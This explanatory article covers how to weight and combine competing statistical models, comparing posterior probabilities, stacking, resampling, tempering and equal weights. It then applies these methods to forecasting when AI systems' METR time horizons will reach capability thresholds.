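Choosing a single model usually does little harm when that model has nearly all the posterior probability, which can be checked quickly from the difference in BIC between two models. *Prediction of cancer survival for cohorts of patients most recently diagnosed* converts a difference of 2 into odds of 2.7 to 1, and a difference of 8 into odds of 55 to 1. With only two models and equal prior probabilities, the better model would have a weight of 73 percent in the first case and 98 percent in the second.

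In the colon cancer trial, Bartoš and colleagues found that the log-normal model had 99 percent of the probability among the five models they averaged to estimate the treatment effect, leaving almost no weight for the other four. Yet only about 24 percent of the patients had relapsed or died, and the estimates of average survival without relapse were 19 and 23 years for the two treatment groups. The 99 percent weight means that the log-normal fitted the data from the trial period much better than the other models did, but the weight is little evidence that the model's predictions for year 20 are accurate.

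Using only the dominant model is also inadequate if a low-weight model, such as one that Occam's window would drop, makes a very different prediction that matters to the decision. That low-weight model could account for most of the risk to someone insuring against the event never happening.

Selecting a single model is harmless, whatever the weights, when the candidates give similar forecasts. If the planner wanted to know when the fleet will reach 400 buses instead of 900, the exponential curve would give year 10.9 and the levelling-off curve year 11.6, so she could use either. In the leukaemia trial that Shiba and colleagues analysed, selecting the most probable model would have changed the equal-prior estimate of average survival by less than a year, although some of the candidates' estimates were further apart.

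Draper adds that averaging should gain little when there are many observations for each predictor, because searching the data for a model then does little harm. This rule is sound for predicting new cases that resemble the old ones. It may fail for a distant date, because even a large sample may come entirely from the years in which the curves coincide.

Sometimes a forecaster needs one model that people can understand or use. The averaged body-fat forecast requires all 13 measurements, whereas the most probable model needs only weight, abdomen and wrist. According to both Draper and the tutorial, a fuller analysis should compare the accuracy of the predictions with the cost of collecting the data. A clinic might reasonably accept slightly worse predictions so that it can take three measurements instead of 13.

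The bus planner has no such costs to save, but she may have to explain the forecast to a council. She can show the exponential curve as an illustration if its assumptions are the easiest to follow. The probability printed beside it should still be the averaged 56 percent chance of 900 buses by year 16, not the exponential model's 90 percent.

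## When posterior model probabilities are overconfident, and other ways to weight models

The planner's weights of 0.6 for exponential growth and 0.4 for levelling off are probabilities only if one of the two curves produced the counts, and a real fleet is unlikely to follow either exactly.

Yao and colleagues set out the three terms statisticians use for how a list of candidate models relates to the true process. In the M-closed setting, one of the candidates is the true process, but the forecaster doesn't know which. In the M-complete setting, she could describe the true process but prefers candidates that are easier to calculate or explain. In the M-open setting, which includes most forecasts of dates, none of the candidates is the true process and she can't write that process down.

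In the M-open setting, a model's weight still reflects its prior probability and its forecasting record. But it is no longer the probability that the model is right, and it can come very close to 1 for a model that is plainly wrong.

### Collapse onto the closest model

The usual measure of how wrong a model is, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares the model's density f with the true density g:

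D(g, f) = ∫ g(x) log[g(x)/f(x)] dx

This is the average log score per observation that a forecaster loses by using f instead of g. It is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. For a model with unknown parameters, f uses the values that bring it closest to g.

After n independent observations, the log Bayes factor for model 1 over model 2 is roughly n × (D₂ − D₁), plus random variation that grows with the square root of n. If the divergences differ by only 0.01, 1,000 observations give an expected log Bayes factor of 10, or odds of 22,000 to 1. With enough data, the closest model usually gets almost all the weight, so averaging gives nearly the same forecast as selecting that model.

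The collapse is harmful when a mixture would forecast better than any single candidate. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, give the example of a fair coin and two models, one with a 40 percent chance of heads and one with 60 percent. An equal mixture of the two correctly gives the next toss a 50 percent chance of heads. But Bayes' theorem compares a 40 percent chance on every toss with a 60 percent chance on every toss. If 506 of 1,000 tosses are heads, an unremarkable result for a fair coin, the odds are 1.5¹², or 130 to 1, in favour of the second model. That model gets a weight of 0.992, so the averaged forecast for the next toss is about 60 percent.

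Neither model is closer to the truth, so chance determines which one gets more weight. More data make the weights more extreme without making them more informative. Yang and Zhu calculate that the weights stay between 1 and 99 percent in 27 percent of datasets with 1,000 tosses, but in only 0.9 percent of datasets with a million.

If one model is slightly closer to the truth than the others, its weight eventually approaches 1, but the weights can favour a worse model for a long time before that. Suppose a coin is fair and two models put the chance of heads at 42 and 60 percent. After 1,000 tosses, the log Bayes factor favours the 42 percent model, which is closer, by 7.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 11.5 across datasets. The 60 percent model gets more than 99 percent of the weight in 14.8 percent of datasets.

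This could not happen so often if one of two candidates with equal prior probability were right. The ratio of the wrong model's likelihood to the right one's averages 1 over datasets generated by the right model, so it can reach 99 in at most 1 in 99 of them.

Yang and Zhu found the problem only when the models were wrong in opposite directions. If both models put the chance of heads too low, at 40 and 42 percent, the closer one gets the higher posterior probability, as it should. The planner's curves could easily be wrong in opposite directions, because a fleet whose growth slows without stopping would fall between them.

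Yang and Zhu tried to explain why biologists often got posterior probabilities near 100 percent for evolutionary trees that contradicted one another. In one simulation with 10,000 DNA sites and a slightly wrong model of how DNA changes, an incorrect tree had a posterior probability above 99 percent in 17 percent of datasets.

### Weights that change from one dataset to the next

In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) found similar behaviour in a well-known model of the economy. Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters had compared a base version of the model, which describes seven economic series, with eight variants that held some of its parameters fixed. One variant had a posterior probability of 0.99 and the base version had 0.01.

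Oelrich and colleagues made 1,000 new datasets by resampling blocks of the series, then recalculated the model probabilities for each. Only 35 percent of the datasets gave any model a probability above 0.99, and five different models reached that level. Cutting the series into blocks breaks some of the links between neighbouring periods, so these results are approximate, but they are hard to reconcile with near-certainty about one variant. Smets and Wouters continued with the base version.

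A second example came from brain scans of 25 people listening to speech. The original analysis conclusively supported one of three brain regions as the one that received the sound. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the people, some resamples supported a different region just as conclusively.

To find the causes, they derived how much the log Bayes factor of two linear regressions varies between datasets from the same process. The variance has three causes:

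- The models' best approximations to the truth are far apart.
- The models are flexible in ways they do not share, so each can follow random patterns that the other can't.
- The models assume less random scatter than there really is, which magnifies both of the other effects.

Very wrong models can differ more from each other, so how wrong the models are affects the formula's result indirectly.

A version of the third cause could arise if the planner switched from yearly to monthly counts. Suppose a random deviation lasts all year, so that the year's twelve counts are all too high or all too low. They contain little more evidence than one count, but models that treat them as independent will multiply the log Bayes factor by about 12. A Bayes factor of 1.5 becomes 1.5¹², or about 130, which raises the exponential model's weight from 0.6 to 0.992 and the forecast chance of 900 buses by year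 16 from 56 to 89 percent.

The first cause seems to conflict with Draper's advice to include widely differing models from the corners of the model space. Oelrich and colleagues think this advice is good if one can also include many intermediate models. They warn that with only a few isolated models, the weights are very likely to be overconfident.

The conflict is smaller than it looks when forecasting dates, because Draper wants models whose predictions differ, while the variance depends on how far apart the models are over the data already observed. The planner's two curves nearly coincide over the recorded years but give very different dates. With their parameters fixed, the log Bayes factor has a standard deviation of about 1.1 between datasets, which changes the odds by a factor of 3. If the true scatter were 20 percent instead of the assumed 10, the standard deviation would be 2.3,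 which changes the odds by a factor of almost 10. Those weights are imprecise, but leaving out one of the curves would be worse.

### When the weight moves to worse models

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show that the weights need not settle on the closest model. In their simplest simulation, they flip a fair coin for each data point. If it lands heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is random noise around zero. If it lands tails, both x and y are exactly zero. The best description of the trend is a flat line at zero.

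The candidates were polynomials of increasing degree, starting with the flat line, and all of them assumed the same amount of noise at every x. The flat line had substantial prior probability and was the closest candidate in Kullback-Leibler divergence, but with 100 points the averaged curve still followed the noise and predicted badly. In the main experiments, which used many separate predictors instead of powers of x, the weight moved to larger and larger models as the sample grew. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the noiseless points, ordinary averaging worked very well.

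In the journal version, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) attribute the failure to what they call hypercompression. A mixture of many complicated models can imitate noise that varies with x, which no single candidate can do. The mixture therefore gets a better log score than even the closest candidate, and the posterior gives more weight to the models that contribute to the mixture.

Grünwald and van Ommen say that ordinary averaging is fine for a forecaster who cares only about the log score. But it did badly on squared error and on estimating its own squared error, so it would estimate the trend itself poorly. Standard alternatives, including AIC, BIC and cross-validation, also had serious problems in this setting. The evidence comes from simulations, and Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often real data behave this way.

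### Stacking

A forecaster who uses stacking stops asking which model is right and looks for the mixture that predicts best.

1. Leave out one observation, fit every model to the rest, and record the probability that each model gives to the missing observation.
2. Repeat this for every observation.
3. Find the weights, none negative and all adding up to 1, that maximise the average log score of the mixture:

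(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)

4. Refit the models to all the data and combine their forecasts with these weights.

Here y₋ᵢ means all the observations except the i-th. The sum over models is inside the logarithm, so a model gets weight for doing well on observations that the other models predict badly.

Suppose the planner has records from ten other regions and uses each model to forecast the period in which a left-out region reached its target. In six regions, the exponential model gave the correct period a probability of 0.5 and the levelling-off model gave it 0.1. In the other four, the probabilities were the other way round. If w is the weight of the exponential model, the total log score is

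6 log(0.1 + 0.4w) + 4 log(0.5 − 0.4w)

which is highest at w = 0.65. Multiplying each model's probabilities together, as Bayes' theorem does, gives odds of 5⁶/5⁴, or 25 to 1.

| Method | Weight of exponential model | Total log score |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better model | 1 | −13.4 |
| Multiply the probabilities | 0.96 | −13.0 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | −12.0 |
| Stacking | 0.65 | −11.8 |

The comparison makes stacking look slightly better than it is, because the planner chose its weight using the same ten regions. With 100 regions in the same proportions, stacking would still give 0.65, while multiplying would give odds of about 10¹⁴ to 1.

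*Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth, 2024) explains that a posterior model probability is the probability that a given model generated all the data, whereas a stacking weight estimates the probability that a new observation comes from that model. If some regions' fleets grow exponentially and others level off, the planner wants the stacking weight for a new region.

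Yao and colleagues tested stacking on data from a bell curve centred on 3.4, using eight candidate bell curves centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8, all with the correct standard deviation of 1. Model averaging moves its weight to the curve centred on 3, whose divergence from the true curve is 0.08. A mixture with about 62 percent of the weight on that curve and 38 percent on the curve centred on 4 has a divergence of 0.01. Stacking gave better forecasts than model averaging except in extremely small samples. Adding copies of the curve centred on 4 made model averaging worse but left stacking unchanged, so stacking needs no special prior to deal with near-copies.

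They also simulated regressions with 15 predictors. When each candidate used only one predictor, so that none was right, stacking beat averaging and selection at almost every sample size. When the list included the true model, stacking and most other methods found it in large samples, but averaging did not, because it is sensitive to the parameter priors.

Andrew Gelman, one of Yao's co-authors, wrote in a blog post named after the Oelrich paper, *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), that stacking and similar methods seem to work much better than model averaging for separate models. He is usually happy with ordinary Bayesian updating for continuous parameters. He finds it unsatisfactory to treat the two cases differently, since a forecaster can often turn a list of models into one continuous family, and he counts this among the field's open problems.

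Refitting every model once for each observation takes a lot of computation. Yao and colleagues avoid most of it by reweighting the posterior draws from a single fit. They found the resulting scores poor when there were fewer than five observations per parameter, and the planner has about ten counts for the four parameters of her levelling-off model. Leaving out a year from the middle of her series would also test how well a curve fills a gap, which is much easier than predicting beyond the end of the series. Stacking can also set a model's weight to exactly zero. If no past observation favours the model in which the event never happens, the forecast may leave out that possibility.

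### Optimal prediction pools

John Geweke and Gianni Amisano proposed a version for time series in 2011. It chooses the weights that maximise

Σₜ log Σₖ wₖ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, Mₖ)

Each model forecasts each observation using only the earlier ones. Multiplying the probabilities a model gave to the actual observations yields its marginal likelihood, and posterior model probabilities come from comparing these products across models. A pool uses the same probabilities but takes a weighted average across models at each time before multiplying over time. A model that does well only in recessions can therefore keep a useful weight in a pool, even if its overall record is poor.

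A pool needs a long record, because the earliest forecasts rest on very little data. The planner could hardly fit four parameters before her fifth count, which leaves about six forecasts for choosing the weights. Those forecasts are for only one year ahead, where her curves are nearly the same. She could score forecasts made five or ten years ahead, but she would have even fewer of them.

### Averaging over resampled data

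Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, keep Bayes' theorem but apply it to many slightly different datasets. The method, called BayesBag, has three steps:

1. Draw M observations at random from the original N, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the posterior model probabilities as if these were the data.
3. Repeat about 100 times and average the probabilities.

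A model that ranks first only because of a few observations will rank lower in many of the resamples, so its average weight stays moderate. For the coin that gave 506 heads in 1,000 tosses, averaging lowers the second model's weight from 0.992 to about 0.65.

Huggins and Miller prove that when two wrong models are equally good, the ordinary posterior probability of either model ends up near 0 half the time and near 1 the other half. If the resampled version uses as many draws (M) as there are observations (N), its probability is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 1, which is better but still unstable. It settles on one half only if M grows more slowly than N. They suggest M = N^0.95 as a default, or about 700 draws from 1,000 observations. If the models are probably badly wrong and data are plentiful, they suggest N^0.75, or about 180 draws.

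The method takes about 100 times as much computation, although it can run in parallel. When one of the candidates is right, the weights are slightly underconfident. The theory also assumes independent observations. A commenter on Gelman's post said time series were an unsolved case and suggested resampling blocks, as Oelrich and colleagues did. Ten yearly counts on a rising curve are too few to divide into useful blocks.

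### Tempered likelihoods

A forecaster who thinks her models overstate the evidence can weaken it directly by raising the likelihood to a power η (eta) between 0 and 1:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) × p(data | θ)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' theorem, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. If the models have no unknown parameters, tempering raises the Bayes factor to the power η. In the monthly bus count example, η = 1/12 brings the exaggerated Bayes factor of 130 back down to 1.5.

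Choosing η is difficult. The planner could choose 1/12 only because she knew how the deviations persisted, and with that knowledge she would do better to put the persistence into the models. Grünwald and van Ommen choose η from the data with SafeBayes, which checks how well the tempered posterior predicts each observation from the earlier ones. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes set η to about 0.4 and largely removed the overfitting. When the models were correct, it did almost as well as ordinary updating. In a related regression problem, treating η as another unknown parameter and updating it by Bayes' theorem did not lower it enough.

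SafeBayes requires fitting the models for several values of η. Tempering also widens the parameter uncertainty within each model, even if that uncertainty wasn't too narrow.

### Equal weights

The simplest alternative is to give every model the same weight. These weights aren't estimated, so they have no sampling error and can't collapse onto one model. Wang and colleagues describe a "forecast combination puzzle" in which simple averages often beat weighting schemes that should be better in theory. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third for yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts. The ten-region example suggests one reason. Moving from equal weights to the best possible ones improved the total log score by only 0.2, so even a modest error in estimating the weights could cancel the gain.

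Most of this evidence concerns single-number forecasts, not whole distributions, and it comes from lists of reasonable models. Equal weights give a bad model as much influence as a good one, and they give near-copies of the same model too much combined influence. Reichelt and colleagues found that equal weights sometimes predicted better than posterior model probabilities but could do very badly.

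### Comparisons from 2026

The coin example shows how far the methods can differ on the same data. The table lists the weight, under each method, of the model with a 60 percent chance of heads after 506 heads in 1,000 tosses, and the resulting forecast for the next toss. The tempered version uses η = 0.1 as an illustration.

| Method | Weight | Chance of heads on the next toss |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior model probability | 0.99 | 60% |
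| Averaged over resampled data | 0.65 | 53% |
| Tempered likelihood | 0.62 | 52% |
| Stacking | 0.53 | 51% |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 50% |

Equal weights are ideal for a fair coin, but in tests on less convenient problems no method has such a clear advantage. *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (Vassend, 2026) addresses stacking's weakness in small samples. Its method estimates each model's "optimism", which is how far the model's fit to the data overstates its accuracy on new data. It then searches for a mixture that fits well, with a penalty for moving far from starting weights that favour the less optimistic models.

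In simulated regressions with 10 to 200 observations, Vassend compared this new method with stacking and with weights that, like posterior probabilities, grow exponentially with a model's total score. Stacking did much worse than the other two in very small samples. In larger samples, stacking matched the new method, and both beat the exponential weights.

Vassend also combined six machine-learning models on 12 real datasets. The new method had the best log score on nine, but by small margins. Its average loss was 0.337, compared with 0.341 for stacking and 0.344 for the exponential weights. Vassend writes that the exponential weights beat stacking on the four smallest datasets, but in the published scores they do so only on the two with fewer than 100 observations.

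Riha and colleagues (2026), in *To select or not to select*, asked whether combining models is necessary. They compared selection, averaging and stacking for two models, one with an effect and one without it. Over the range of effect sizes they considered, always using the fuller model gave the best expected performance, although it could overfit when the effect was small. Selection by Bayes factor was particularly prone to large losses. The fuller model had the true structure, so this result supports building one larger model only when the forecaster can include the features that matter.

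*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) tests a system in which a language model proposes the candidate models from a written description of the problem. Posterior probabilities put most of the weight on one candidate, while stacking spread it over several. The two combinations predicted held-out data equally well, as measured by log score.

In probabilistic forecasting more broadly, Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Point Forecasts* that no approach to uncertainty was best across their tasks. The ranking depended on whether they judged accuracy, calibration or computing time.

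### Weights for a distant date

Every method described here except equal weighting bases its weights on past observations, which may have little bearing on a distant event. Two sets of weights with the same score on held-out data can give very different dates for the event if the models' forecasts diverge later.

Posterior probabilities have one advantage over stacking when two models predicted the past equally well, such as the exponential curve with and without the end of the subsidy. The two models keep their prior odds, even if the data are resampled or tempered. With stacking, every way of dividing the weight between them gives the same score, so the split depends on the software's starting point or on an added penalty.

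A long, detailed record can make the overconfidence worse. Hundreds of monthly counts might give one curve a weight of 0.99 because it describes the seasonal pattern better, even though that pattern is unrelated to whether the fleet will level off at 1,000 buses. The planner can reduce this risk by choosing the weights that score best on the kind of forecast she needs, such as forecasts made at year 10 in comparable regions, including some whose fleets later stopped growing.

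The chance of 900 buses by year 16 is 60 percent with the weight of 0.65 from the ten regions, 47.5 percent with equal weights, and 56 percent with her original posterior probabilities. These figures are close enough that she could publish any of them along with the range. The range shouldn't include the 89 percent from the monthly counts, because that figure came from counting the same evidence twelve times.

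## Forecasting when AI systems reach a capability threshold

Forecasts of AI progress raise the same problem as the bus fleet. Several curves fit the record of past AI systems, but their predictions of when a system will reach a given threshold differ by years, and one curve may level off below it. Here, "AI" means a system such as GPT-5, and "model" means a statistical model.

### Ability measured in hours of human work

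The research nonprofit METR measures each AI's "50 percent time horizon", the length of task at which the AI succeeds half the time. Task length is how long a human expert takes and serves as a measure of difficulty, so an AI with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

METR explains the calculation in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Experts attempt each task, and METR usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The AI then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

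log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes. The left side is zero when p is one half, so the horizon is the t for which log₂ t = α/β. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

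Estimates of AI time horizons have risen quickly and become less precise. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, with a 95 percent interval from under two hours to over twenty. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

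METR published a revised evaluation on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a 40-hour work week, and that the time horizon, the length of tasks AI can finish, is doubling every 3.6 months. Progress was weaker on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked AIs to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

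### METR's case for exponential growth

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, its researchers fitted three curves to the horizons of AIs released since 2019. The exponential, with a doubling time of about seven months, fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would become infinite at a finite date. They also tried a logistic curve, which levels off, but the fitted curve did not begin to slow until far in the future.

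METR still prefers the exponential to a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason to distrust any single estimate, and for a forecaster who averages models, it is also a reason to keep the logistic curve among the candidates and give its ceiling a wide prior, since the same data can't rule out a ceiling.

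### Four shapes for the same record

In February 2026, the statistician Jonas Moss fitted four growth shapes to METR's data in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. He used item response theory, a method from educational testing in which each AI has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on both. In his model, difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs, plus a random deviation because some tasks are unusually hard for their length. Ability follows a trend in the AI's release date, with some scatter.

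The four trends were linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating. A linear trend in ability means the horizon grows exponentially, here doubling every 4.3 months (95 percent interval 3.7 to 5.1). The quadratic and the fitted power law both accelerate, so each doubling takes less time than the last. All four trends fitted about equally well.

Moss calculated when each would reach a horizon of one month and of 125 years. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that associates it with an AI able to automate coding.

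| Trend | One month, mean date | 125 years, mean date | 125 years, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | – |

The dates make sense only if a month is about 730 hours and 125 years is about 1.1 million hours. If a month meant 167 working hours, the linear trend would put the horizon below five hours in November 2026, no higher than METR had measured a year before. Counting 2,000 working hours to a year would move the linear trend's date about nine months earlier.

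Moss did not average the four shapes, but the published intervals are enough to approximate the average. The table below assumes that the wait after the start of 2027 is lognormal for each of the three shapes that cross the threshold. This assumption matches the published intervals and comes within two months of the published means. The table treats the saturating shape as never crossing. The last column assumes equal weights because Moss published no posterior model probabilities.

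| 125-year horizon by the end of | Linear | Quadratic | Power law | Saturating | Averaged, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | under 1% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 4% |
| 2029 | under 1% | 57% | 32% | 0% | 22% |
| 2030 | under 1% | 87% | 70% | 0% | 39% |
| 2032 | 79% | 99% | 97% | 0% | 69% |
| 2035 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 0% | 75% |

The linear trend alone gives almost no chance of a crossing by the end of 2030, compared with 39 percent for the model-averaged forecast. Disagreement between the trend shapes accounts for about two thirds of the variance in whether the crossing happens by then. The model-averaged forecast has a median of late 2031 and a 10th to 90th percentile range from the middle of 2029 to "never". Averaging the three finite mean dates would give the end of 2030 and hide the one-in-four chance that the horizon never reaches the threshold.

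The 39 percent depends heavily on the equal weights. Two of the four shapes accelerate, so acceleration gets half the probability merely because Moss listed two versions of it. Dividing the weight equally between steady growth, acceleration and saturation lowers the chance by the end of 2030 to 26 percent and raises the chance that the threshold is never reached to a third. Giving the saturating shape 10 percent and the others 30 percent each instead raises the 2030 figure to 47 percent. METR's data are little help in choosing among these weights, so the choice rests mainly on the forecaster's priors, as Moss acknowledges.

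### What a six-point gap in cross-validation means

Moss compared the four fits by leave-one-out cross-validation, and the best and worst differed by at most about six points. That gap can't be converted directly into posterior model weights, because the scores are not marginal likelihoods. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each observation is predicted by a model fitted to all the others, so the score largely leaves out the penalty for a vague prior. Treating the six points as a difference in log marginal likelihood would favor the best fit over the worst by a factor of e⁶, or about 400, and leave the worst with almost no weight.

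The earlier example of ten yes-or-no outcomes has a gap of the same size. After ten yeses, the model with an unknown chance predicts each left-out outcome with probability 10/11, and the model with a fixed chance predicts it with probability 1/2. Their cross-validation scores are −0.95 and −6.93, a gap of about six points. Exponentiating that gap gives about 395, but the Bayes factor is only 93.

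A gap also needs a standard error, calculated from the differences between the two models' scores on each observation. Without one, a six-point gap is not enough to tell whether two shapes really differ. If the standard error were 4, for example, the gap would be 1.5 standard errors, and a 95 percent interval would run from −1.8 to 13.8 points. Exponentiated, those limits range from 6 to 1 in favor of the lower-scoring model to almost a million to 1 against it. If the standard error were 1, the same gap would be clear evidence of better prediction. The gap is small for each observation, though. With METR's 228 tasks and only ten AIs, it would mean that one model gave each result about 0.3 percent more probability than the other.

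Even a clear difference might be weak evidence about the trend. If each left-out observation is one AI's result on one task, as is usual with this method, the same AI's results on all the other tasks remain in the data. Its ability can be estimated from those results, almost regardless of which curve joins it to earlier and later AIs. A forecaster who wants to compare curves should leave out all the later AIs and predict their results from those of the earlier ones.

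Korenblit, a data science student, responded to the post by using stacking to combine the linear trend with one that is straight on the log scale except for a single bend. The bend fell in early 2024, and the slope after it was more than seven times as steep. The trend with the bend got 64 percent of the stacking weight, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win", since the two trends fitted almost equally well. The 64 percent is a stacking weight, not the probability that growth changed speed in 2024.

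### Accelerated or still accelerating?

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, tested forecasts of later AIs from earlier ones on four measures of ability, including the logarithm of METR's horizon. The team fitted eight curves to the early part of each record, measured how well they predicted what came next, then added one observation and repeated the process. The main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead.

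Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. The exception was a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Across the other three, a pair of straight lines performed best, with one line for older AIs and one for "reasoning" AIs, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. The reasoning line was two to three times as steep as the line for older AIs. Several smoothly accelerating curves also performed well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

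A long-range forecast depends heavily on whether growth sped up once or is still speeding up. Two straight lines describe a single change around 2024 followed by steady exponential growth. Extending the steeper line gives a forecast like Moss's linear one, which puts the date in 2032. A quadratic fitted to the same bend implies that doublings will keep getting faster, and puts the date in 2029. Six-month predictions can hardly distinguish the two models, so Epoch AI's evidence of acceleration supports the earlier date less than it first appears to.

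In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in February 2026 that growth was falling below a steady exponential. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading AIs released up to November 2025, and estimated that the inflection point, after which growth slows, was June 6, 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

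That comparison favors their curve for reasons unrelated to forecasting. Ge and colleagues minimized squared error in minutes, while METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon. In squared minutes, a 10 percent error on a 160-minute horizon adds 256 to the sum, but a tenfold error on a horizon of a few seconds adds almost nothing. Ge and colleagues also tested their curve on the same data they fitted it to. They acknowledge both problems and say that they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to replace it.

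Later measurements have ruled out the paper's simple S-shaped curve. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. That point came two months before GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling could be no more than about five hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its page, and even the lower end of the interval for that model's horizon, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.

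Ge and colleagues' second model multiplies one S-shaped curve for basic ability by another for reasoning. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then began to level off. By November the reported horizon was about 40 hours, which was above both forecasts, since the old exponential trend implied less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Growth could still level off later. Ge and colleagues argue that a series of breakthroughs, each with its own S-shaped curve, can look exponential until the breakthroughs stop. A saturating model therefore still belongs in the average, but versions with low ceilings should now get negligible weight.

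### Moss's forecasts after nine months

The same 40-hour figure gives a rough check on Moss's other three shapes. The linear trend reaches one month (730 hours) in September 2028 and doubles every 4.3 months, which puts it at about 21 hours in November 2026, 22 months earlier. A smooth accelerating curve that starts at five hours in late 2025 and passes through Moss's two quadratic dates gives about 46 hours for November 2026, and a similar curve through the power-law dates gives about 41 hours.

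The accelerating shapes did better than the linear one, but one measurement should change the weights only a little. The measurement was roughly one doubling above the linear forecast, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a standard deviation of about one doubling for a single horizon. The November result also comes from a revised set of tasks. With an error of about one doubling, the Bayes factor for either accelerating shape over the linear one is about 1.5, which is in the lowest band of Kass and Raftery's scale for strength of evidence.

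The linear model's parameters do worse on this check. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November lies just outside Moss's 95 percent interval. At that rate, a horizon of 40 hours would grow to 125 years by April 2031, two months before the earliest date in the linear model's interval. Moss had warned that the intervals were too narrow because the analysis treated uncertain human times as exact. The linear model's probability of under 1 percent for a crossing by the end of 2030 is therefore out of date, even if growth is exactly exponential.

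### Uncertainty about the scale itself

Errors in the human times affect the forecast date less than the shape of the trend does. METR usually measures those times, but for the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in its expanded set, it reported measuring only 5 and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a late-November reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that allowing for this uncertainty widened the intervals for the horizons by 14 percent but changed doubling times by less than 10 percent. A systematic error could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but at 3.6 months per doubling, that would shift the date by only four or five months.

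The required success rate makes a larger difference. Moss pointed out that an 80 percent success rate could refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a randomly chosen task of that length. Random tasks include some very hard ones, so they give a horizon about ten times shorter. The linear model predicts a 125-year horizon in December 2032 with average tasks and August 2034 with random ones. The quadratic model predicts it in February 2030 and December 2030, respectively. In the comments, a METR researcher questioned the size of the gap. For one recent AI, METR's 80 percent horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's two versions gave about 110 minutes and 5 minutes.

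The longest tasks are also far below the threshold. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

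The longest tasks in the data take humans 30 hours, and nothing shows how human time relates to difficulty for an AI beyond that. The 125-year threshold is about 36,000 times longer. If difficulty levels off somewhere in between, a steadily improving AI could cover that range very quickly, and if difficulty rises more steeply, the horizon could stall. All four of Moss's shapes assume a straight-line relationship throughout, so none of them allows for either possibility. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth observed so far, and their estimates of the AIs' underlying ability track METR's log horizons almost perfectly. But their result means that averaging over trends in ability leaves out a second structural uncertainty, about how to convert ability into hours.

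### When forecasters set the weights by judgment

Since the data can't determine the weights, published AI timelines often use weights that the forecasters chose themselves. Davidson's report weighted its rules about years, research effort and computing power this way. Epoch's 2023 review of published timelines weighted several models by how much its staff trusted each one.

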